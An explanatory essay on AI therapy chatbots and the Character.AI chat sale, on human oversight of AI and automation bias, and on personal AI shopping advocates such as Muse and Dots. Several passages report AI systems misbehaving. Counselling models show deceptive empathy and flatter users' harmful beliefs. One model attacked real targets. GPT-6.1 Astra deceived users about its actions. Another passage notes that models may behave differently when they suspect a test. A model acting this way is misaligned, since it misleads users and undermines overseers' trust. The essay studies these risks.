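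Therapists' duty of confidentiality should also apply to AI systems, but it has to cover more. A therapist forgets details over time, but an AI company can keep every word, train new models on it and store inferences the user has never seen. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health (2024)* argues that people should know what confidentiality to expect, and that opting out of an LLM shouldn't limit their access to care.

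The exception to confidentiality for dangerous clients doesn't scale well. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an app's 10 million users is planning to hurt someone, and that its software classifies 99% of both dangerous and harmless users correctly. It would flag 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the people it flagged would be harmless. A therapist with 30 clients can think hard about each one before calling the police. An app would need people to review the flagged conversations, and even then it should break confidentiality only in clear cases. Offering a crisis line to everyone it flags is much safer, because a mistaken offer does little harm.

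Supervising an AI is in some ways easier than supervising a therapist. A therapist's supervisor usually hears only the therapist's account of a session, while a company's reviewers could read the whole conversation, and one correction could improve millions of other conversations. But users would have to know that people might read their messages. Reviewers would also need to look specifically for vulnerable users, since the models trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with almost everyone else.

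The ban on sexual relationships makes obvious sense for an app that offers therapy, and for any app that children use. It's less clear that the ban should apply to adults who have chosen a romantic AI companion. Therapists break the rule for their own gratification, which isn't a known motive for AI systems, though the company may profit from the user's attachment. The two-year extension applies more generally, since a company that has learned what makes someone lonely shouldn't use that knowledge to win them back after they leave.

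The rule on endings conflicts most directly with how companies make money. Therapists who charge by the session feel some of the same pressure, but they can fill the hour with a new client. An app can serve new users without losing old ones, so if its income depends on how much people use it, it loses income whenever someone leaves. Many users also aren't in treatment, so there is no recovery to mark the end. It would still help to have a weaker rule that apps shouldn't discourage people from leaving and that companies should give users notice before shutting down a companion or changing it greatly.

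Enforcement needs the most change. A licensing board can punish the person who misused a client's trust, and the fear of losing a career deters others. Nobody can deter an AI model that way, so the penalties have to fall on the company and perhaps its managers. But a regulator could license the product. Withdrawing approval from one harmful version would stop millions of conversations at once, whereas a board has to deal with therapists one at a time. However, a new version might need to be tested again.

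### Character.AI's users and their secrets

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At the time it had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

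When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space". But Smalley reports that the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a "therapist" character promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". A psychologist who said this would be bound by it, but the company's policy didn't include the character's promise.

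Character.AI's asset sale included its users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Department of Justice, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in some chats, users told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The company was also selling its risk scores for users it had flagged, so the buyer would get some of the company's judgements about its users as well as their own words.

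The contract signed on 16 November required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The seller's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none for the period after that. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have to delete data when users asked.

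The limits on the buyer are disputed. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users agreed. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law. The court has also appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise it.

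On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction (2026)*, the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the sale will not include accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

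The company has a point about continuity. Deleting everything would break the rule on endings, because users would suddenly lose companions they may have talked to for years. But this justifies transferring data only for people who still use the service. Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million American accounts remain, far more than the 12 million people worldwide who use the platform in a month, so millions of accounts probably belong to people who have stopped using it and gain nothing from the transfer.

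When a clinic is sold, American health privacy law generally lets the buyer take over a psychologist's records only if the same law will apply to the buyer. That law generally doesn't cover companion apps. Balkin argues that a company's duties should "run with the data", meaning that whoever receives the data also takes on the duties, which would give app users similar protection. A company transferring its users' data could also ask each user to opt in to the transfer, and delete the data of anyone who didn't answer.

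Even opting in has limits, because Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations and the buyer gets the models too. Jones points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model learned from it. A therapist can't unlearn a client's secrets either, although nobody can buy the therapist's memory. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered other companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data, and the attorneys general cite those cases.

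An earlier case suggests that courts may be reluctant to go this far. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its ombudsman made recommendations on opt-in consent and a fiduciary duty, according to the headings of the ruling in *23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025). The sale went ahead without every customer having to opt in.

### Do chatbots follow therapists' codes?

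Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Over 18 months, they worked with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors, and examined 137 sessions with LLMs told to act as counsellors. In 110 sessions, peer counsellors talked to the model about their own problems. The other 27 were simulated. They found 15 kinds of ethical violation, including mishandled crises, unfair discrimination and agreement with harmful beliefs. They also describe "deceptive empathy", in which a model uses phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a bond that isn't there.

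The study shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use or whether human counsellors do better. The models it tested are also out of date. *Therapy as an NLP Task (2024)* did compare LLMs with human peers. It found that the models failed to stop or refer users whose problems were beyond their competence, such as self-harm, and agreed too readily with harmful views, a form of flattery that breaches professional ethics when the user is a client.

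Newer tests try to score models against the codes. *TrustMH-Bench (2026)* rates models' ethical reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of APA's five general principles. This is an odd choice, since APA warns against using those principles as a basis for sanctions. A model may also reason well about ethics and then act badly, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked targets it had recognised as real. *When Support Crosses the Line (2026)* comes closer to testing conduct. It uses Chinese law and professional codes to check whether models keep to their obligations as a conversation develops. That is a better test of a companion, because a user may spend an hour wearing down a limit the model respected in its first reply.

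None of these tests can check the rules that apply to the company, because a chatbot could behave perfectly in every session while its owner sold the transcripts.

### What the law requires so far

Several American states have passed laws on AI therapy. Utah's, in force since May 2025, comes closest to therapists' own rules. It generally bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' health information and messages, and it prohibits using what people say to target most advertising. Since July 2025, Nevada has banned companies from offering AI as mental health care. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists can still use AI for tasks such as administration.

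These laws are easiest to apply to products sold as therapy. It's less clear how they apply to a general chatbot that people use as a therapist although nobody advertises it as one. Banning the label could also lead companies to call the same product a wellness coach.

Laws on AI companions cover some of this gap. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. These duties deal mainly with crises and disclosure, and do little to stop a company from using what it knows about a user to keep them talking.

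More state laws on chatbot safety are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorneys general argue that the Character.AI sale could violate them, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

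## Can people oversee an AI that models them better than they model it?

People can probably oversee such a system in many settings, but rarely by having one person approve its output. The rules for therapy chatbots, like most rules for AI, help only if someone notices when a system breaks them. People often miss mistakes made by a system that is usually right, and they may miss more if the system has learned what they find convincing.

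### What an overseer needs

*Human oversight* is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system in use. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. Suppose Marta works for a city and reviews an AI system's recommendations on housing benefit claims. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome, which she lacks if the city sends out rejections before she has read them. She also needs *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge to recognise a problem and know what would fix it, though she doesn't have to know everything about the system. The third condition is *self-control*, which she may lose if the work is so dull that her mind wanders. The last is *fitting intentions*, because a reviewer who wanted to keep foreigners out of the city could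 meet the first three conditions and still do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. So if the city doesn't tell Marta what she needs to know, it gets poor oversight and can't fairly blame her for the results. Overseers seem to feel this too. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people whose drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, if they had never had a meaningful choice.

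*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), written mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, sets two conditions that people and machines must meet as a whole system for humans to have meaningful control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if they changed. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test photos but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system that rejected claims from certain streets might often be right, but it wouldn't be responding to whether the claimant qualified.

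The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. This person doesn't have to be Marta. But suppose the developer knows the system's weaknesses and thinks the city is responsible for its decisions, while everyone at the city accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. Then the condition isn't met, because no single person understands both things.

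### Which conditions the asymmetry affects

The modelling asymmetry most weakens overseers' epistemic access, meaning their understanding of the system they oversee. An overseer who can't predict when the system will fail doesn't know which of its claims to check closely.

It can also weaken her self-control and her intentions. If the developer trains the system on Marta's approvals, its answers might become more convincing without becoming more correct, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. Marta could still reject a recommendation, but she would have fewer occasions to stop and think. After a year of helpful explanations in a style that suits her, she might also start to see herself as the system's colleague instead of its supervisor.

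The asymmetry reduces overseers' causal power least, because a working stop button stops a system however well it models the person pressing the button. Overseers have more difficulty knowing when to press it.

The effect on tracking is less obvious, because a system could respond faithfully to Marta's reasons after changing them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system outside human control to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not their own. By the same logic, Marta wouldn't be in control of a system that carried out wishes it had given her.

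A good model of the overseer can also improve oversight. If the system's model of Marta included her tendency to overlook errors in dates of birth, the system could point those errors out to her. Whether it does depends on what the developer trained it to do, and Marta can't easily check that.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include ones that help decide who gets public benefits or a job. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. For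 remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the August 2026 start date for most high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If Marta's city buys its system in early 2027 and the design stays much the same, the city may have more than three years before it must meet the requirements.

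Sterz and colleagues say that Article 14 covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well but barely addresses intentions. They also find it odd that the law names automation bias but no other bias or pressure that affects overseers, such as exhaustion. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on developers, the Act neglects other causes of the bias, including the work setting. The developer can warn Marta about automation bias, but the city decides how many claims she must process in an hour.

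The article requires that Marta be able to understand the system, but it doesn't require anyone to tell her what the system has inferred about her. It also generally won't help people who use an ordinary chatbot or companion app, since most of these aren't high-risk under the Act.

### How often people miss an AI's mistakes

Experiments have found that automation bias strongly affects people, including experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most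 experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from how much the right ones helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that shows the harm more clearly, because wrong AI advice made their decisions less accurate than their baseline, while correct advice greatly improved them. The radiologists' study also used invented suggestions that were wrong unusually often, and a real system that made so many mistakes might lose its users' trust.

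People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of them, its advice contained deliberate errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who got error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the others scored 14 percentage points lower. All 44 doctors had taken the course, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without it. The trial therefore doesn't establish AI-Rx's conclusion that education can't solve the problem.

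Other training may help more. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers credit the cadets' training, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers and the public sample had answered an earlier survey, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

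The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Automation bias seems weaker when professionals do their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine paid online workers to do something they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. A medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments, since their notes were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. That is encouraging,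 but the analysis doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been badly wrong.

These results are hard to apply to an overseer who works with one very good system for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. It is partly reasonable to check an accurate system less. If Marta reviews 100 claims a day and the system is wrong about one in 500, she will meet a mistake about once a week, and checking every claim fully will seem like a waste of time. But a more accurate system also gives its overseer less practice in catching mistakes.

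Overseers can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Teaching Marta to be suspicious of everything would be a mistake. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on examples of the system's errors, and letting them form their own view of a case before they see its output. Forming their own view first also gives the system less chance to influence them, but it takes longer, and a city that bought the system to save time may not accept the delay.

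### The argument over who decides

In November 2026, leaders of the big AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions over to AI. The argument began with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios reported that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take on some decision-making. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

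Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused his rivals of sloganeering, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed.

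On 30 November the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

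Nobody in this dispute argued publicly for giving up control, so the dispute reveals little about what control requires. Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from that of how much people should let them do and decide alone. The two are hard to keep apart in Marta's office. She signs every rejection, and an elected council can change the rules. But if she approves almost everything the system recommends because it is almost always right, the system makes most of the decisions in practice, even though a person is formally in charge.

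### Does the overseer have to understand the system?

Some people think overseers can't do their job unless they understand the system. Horvitz and West hold a moderate version of this view, that even partial understanding can help overseers catch risks early. The best argument for the view is that every other safeguard depends on someone knowing what to look for. A test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a log is useful only to a reader who can recognise something strange in it. Asking the model isn't enough either, since models in the AI Security Institute's study often acted against their stated views. Someone who understood why a model acted as it did could say something about how it would act in situations nobody had tested.

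But nobody understands today's most capable models that well. Interpretability can reveal some of what a model represents, but not yet everything that produces its behaviour. A strict requirement would therefore rule out nearly all current uses of these models, including harmless ones. And partial understanding doesn't reliably improve supervision. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how the assistant worked tended to accept more of its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

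Others think that tests, logs, separate teams, other AI systems and the power to stop the AI can be enough to oversee it. People already control many things this way. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it works. They know which doses are dangerous, test patients' blood regularly, and can stop the treatment. Similarly, staff in Marta's city could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the AI's. This would reveal many of the system's mistakes even if nobody could explain them.

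Separate teams also reduce the modelling asymmetry. An AI system can learn a lot about someone who talks to it every day, but much less about an auditor who only reads its records. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. That should help outsiders verify what happens inside a lab, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

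*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and interface design second. It distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in when something unusual happens, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results. Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns people in the loop. Someone over the loop is less likely to accept a persuasive recommendation without thinking, because they don't read most of the recommendations. But they may discover a mistake only after the system has made it hundreds of times. This matters more with AI agents, which can act repeatedly before anyone reads their output.

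The comparison with lithium fails in one important way, because lithium doesn't behave differently when a doctor is testing for it. A model that suspects a test may do so. Extra checks are also less useful when they fail together. The chance that two checks both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of problems will get past both. But if the second check misses 80% of the problems that get past the first, 16% will get past both, and the second check will have added little. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may well miss the same problems, and so may two people who find the same kind of explanation convincing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways to help people judge AI answers, found it difficult to give useful help to judges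 who knew that the AI was usually right. So an organisation should measure how often its checks fail together before it relies on having several.

The case for outside checks is stronger when mistakes are common enough to measure and easy to reverse. Benefit claims fit this description if claimants can appeal quickly, and Marta can oversee them without knowing how the system works. The case is much weaker for rare decisions that nobody can undo, such as shutting down part of a power grid, because there may be no second chance to learn from a failure. Even then, not every overseer has to understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. That person needs the authority to stop the system and a job that doesn't depend on keeping it running. If an organisation can't find anyone who understands the system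 well enough for a particular task, it can still refuse to give the system that task.

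## Could a personal AI advocate protect people from other AI systems?

Marta's city can hire auditors to check its AI system, but someone buying a phone from a shop's chatbot usually has nobody to check the chatbot for them. A *personal AI advocate* could do this. It is an AI agent that represents one user in dealings with other AI systems and owes that user loyalty. An advocate could probably get people better prices and keep some of their private information from sellers. But it would also have more information about them than any shop does, so it would protect them only if it was loyal, and the personal agents now on sale give users little assurance of that.

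### From guardians to advocates

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, proposed "AI guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. These AI systems would check whether other AI systems, such as self-driving cars, obey the law and human values. UW CSE's *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016) quotes their argument that every society has had oversight, for example from supervisors, accountants and school principals.

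A guardian that stops a car from speeding protects everyone on the road. Quartz's *Ethics bots could soothe fears about AI taking control of humanity* describes a more personal system, an "ethics bot" that gives a car its owner's preferences, such as saving fuel over arriving early. This helps people with a car that is already supposed to serve them, but not with a system that serves somebody else.

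In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect people to end up with one AI assistant that handles most of what they do online. That assistant could be a *platform agent*, which a company such as Amazon, Google or Meta controls and designs to serve its own interests. A platform agent acts as a go-between for its users and other parties, and it also decides which parties those users get to deal with. An *agent advocate* acts only for its user, as a lawyer does for a client.

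Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents are the likely outcome because platform companies already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. They particularly worry about the modelling asymmetry. Today's targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and usually has little effect on any one person, but platform agents would "know their users like a close friend".

An advocate could use the same knowledge on the user's behalf. It could visit a social network and bring back the interesting posts without the advertising or tracking. It could also read a paywalled article and decide whether it was worth the price. If not, it would delete the article in a way the publisher could verify, so the publisher would lose nothing.

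An advocate could also help with the problems of consent described earlier. If Lena's companion app asked for permanent access to her conversations just after she had said she was lonely, the advocate could suggest that she wait until morning to decide.

### Buying a washing machine

Suppose Nadia's washing machine breaks on a Thursday. She has a baby and would pay up to $600 for a new machine by Saturday. A shop would sell her a suitable one for as little as $420. Any price between $420 and $600 leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over the $180 difference.

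Without an advocate, Nadia tells the shop's AI assistant about the broken machine and the baby. The assistant infers that she is in a hurry and not very sensitive to price. It offers her the machine for $560 with Saturday delivery and adds that only two are left. She accepts, and the shop gets $140 of the $180.

With an advocate, Nadia explains the situation to her own agent instead. The agent asks several shops about machines of the right size and all their delivery dates, without mentioning the baby or the deadline. It predicts that the shop's assistant will try to create urgency, and warns Nadia that it can't verify the claim about stock. It uses the other shops' offers to negotiate a price of $470. Nadia saves $90, and the shop still earns $50 more than its minimum.

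Withholding information can also hurt her. The shop might have had a free delivery slot for urgent cases but not offered it because nobody there knew hers was urgent. A good advocate has to judge which facts will get its user better service and which will only raise the price.

An advocate with many users can also compare what the same shop tells different people. A customer who sees only their own price can't tell whether it's unusually high. Advocates for a thousand users could tell if they shared the prices they were offered. They could also notice that the shop had been claiming since March to have only two machines left. But to share prices, the advocates have to send some information about purchases to each other or to a central service, which makes it harder to keep users' data private.

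### When AI agents bargain for people

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested LLM agents negotiating the prices of real consumer products, with one agent acting for the buyer and another for the seller. Some models got significantly better deals than others. Agents also made mistakes that cost their own side money, such as overspending or accepting unreasonable terms, so even a loyal advocate can harm its user.

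*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for invented customers searched for businesses, asked the businesses' agents questions, negotiated and paid. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search gave them good options, but did worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. In such a market, a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by offering something better, and customers would get worse deals because their own agents chose too quickly.

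In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's belongings. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its model Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with each other for a week and couldn't consult the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

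Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the trades. In two of the four versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

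The participants mostly didn't notice. Afterwards they saw their results from all four versions, without knowing which model had represented them in each. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even-handed, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some may have preferred Haiku's results for good reasons, such as getting an item they liked more. But people in a real market would see only one result, so they would be even less likely to notice a bad price.

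Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the prices sellers had asked for. Better instructions may therefore not make up for a weak agent.

The agents' models of their users were also incomplete. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, because its model of him included his taste in snowboards but not the fact that he had this one.

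Project Deal is the best evidence so far that AI agents can trade for real people, but it only weakly supports the idea that advocates protect them. The participants were colleagues who wanted each other to be satisfied, and none of the agents worked for a company trying to maximise its profit. Nobody bargained without an agent, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better that way. The two models are also no longer current, and the gap between today's strong and weak models could be larger or smaller.

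### Muse and Dots

Two large AI companies launched personal agents in September 2026, one of which was Meta's Muse. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) mentions one user who said Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill, which is what an advocate should do.

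*OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, run on cloud computers, learn their users' preferences and can connect to thousands of apps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that in early tests by the journalist Casey Newton, a Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and found the documents he needed for an insurance form.

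Both companies limit what their agents may do alone. Dots have approval controls. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that lets Muse do low-risk tasks but makes it stop and ask before anything consequential. Muse also leaves a record of every action and can't see its users' passwords or card details. These controls help against accidents and theft but do less about biased recommendations, because a user who has approved a hundred sensible purchases may approve the next one without thinking.

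The main difference between the two products is who pays. Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says it contains no advertising. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. They used it most often for shopping and spent over $200 per purchase on average.

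This fee gives Meta a reason to prefer some purchases to others. Suppose the fee is 5%. If Nadia buys her washing machine through Muse for $560, Meta earns $28. If Muse bargains the price down to $470, Meta earns $23.50. If Muse tells her that a $15 part would fix the old machine, Meta earns less than a dollar, or nothing if the parts shop doesn't pay fees. Kapoor and colleagues had warned in 2025 that platform agents might favour sellers who share revenue with the platform.

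There's no public evidence that Muse steers people towards sellers who pay, but the arrangement would reward Meta if it did. Meta could argue that it will earn more in the long run from satisfied users who keep shopping through Muse, and that may well limit how far it favours one seller over another. But Anthropic's volunteers didn't notice that they had got worse prices, so users can be satisfied without being well served.

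Dots are closer to an advocate in this respect, because their users pay for them. At launch, OpenAI offered them only to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium users, as Kanchwala reports. Subscription income doesn't depend on which washing machine Nadia buys, or whether she buys one. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, and many of them may not pay for a subscription.

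An advocate also has to report truthfully on what it has done. The day before launching Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned than the scrapped model, though users mostly have to trust the company on this.

Neither company has promised to act only in its users' interests. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the word "agent" may suggest such a duty where none exists. The confusion is understandable, because estate agents and literary agents do owe their clients loyalty.

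### Who guards the advocate?

To bargain for Nadia, an advocate has to know what she can afford and how badly she wants something. This information would be valuable to a shop. If the advocate or its owner misuses it, she is worse off than if she had shopped alone, because one company has all the information she would otherwise have revealed in pieces to many shops. The Etzionis recognised a version of this problem in 2016, in a section of their article headed "Who Will Guard the AI Guardians?"

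One reply is to keep the information where the company can't see it. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. In September Meta said that later in the year it would release a confidential version of Muse that even Meta couldn't look inside. Until then, as Constantin points out, nothing built into the system enforces Meta's promise to keep conversations away from advertising, and the company could change that policy.

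This kind of privacy doesn't guarantee that the advocate will act in its user's interests. A model that had learned in training to favour certain shops would favour them just as much on Nadia's phone, and it could use all the information it had about her to do so. Keeping the model on a phone may also make it weaker. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought that running capable advocates entirely on people's devices would be technically infeasible for some time. If a private advocate were weaker by the same margin as Haiku, its user might lose about an eighth of the price on each deal.

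Kapoor and colleagues also want advocates to use open models, which anyone can download and run. If a company builds an advocate on someone else's closed model, the model's owner could change its terms or strategy. With an open model, outsiders can check that nobody has quietly replaced it, and they can test it as often as they like. But they can't tell whose interests it serves by examining its internal numbers, and many of the best open models come from platform companies or from China. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public models.

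Another reply is to make loyalty a legal obligation by placing a fiduciary duty on the company behind the advocate. Kapoor and colleagues suggest digital credentials that certify that an agent meets this duty and identify who is responsible for it. They admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI agent is loyal, and that companies selling advocates will face the same temptations as platforms.

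Even so, an auditor could test for the most obvious kind of disloyalty without understanding how the model works. The auditor could give an advocate thousands of invented shopping requests, change only which of two similar products pays a commission, and see whether the recommendations change. A loyal advocate's recommendations would stay the same. The test would catch an advocate that simply favored whichever product paid a commission, but it might miss one that treats long-standing users differently from new ones.

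Banning commissions would be simpler still. Users would then have to pay for their advocates in some other way, and many might prefer a free one with a conflict of interest. Kapoor and colleagues expect some people to choose platform agents for their greater convenience.

Even a loyal advocate could become hard to leave, because a new one would have to spend years learning the same things about its user. Kapoor and colleagues propose applying existing data portability rules to agents from the start. Nadia would benefit most if she could take both her messages and the advocate's conclusions about her to a new advocate.

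### Stronger advocates for richer people

If better models get better deals, people who can afford them will pay less for the same goods. In Project Deal, buyers with Haiku paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while buyers with Opus paid them $18.63. Part of this gap may come from differences in what they bought, but comparisons of identical items show a gap in the same direction. A similar percentage difference over a year of rent, insurance and shopping would add up to a lot of money, and poorer people would pay most of it.

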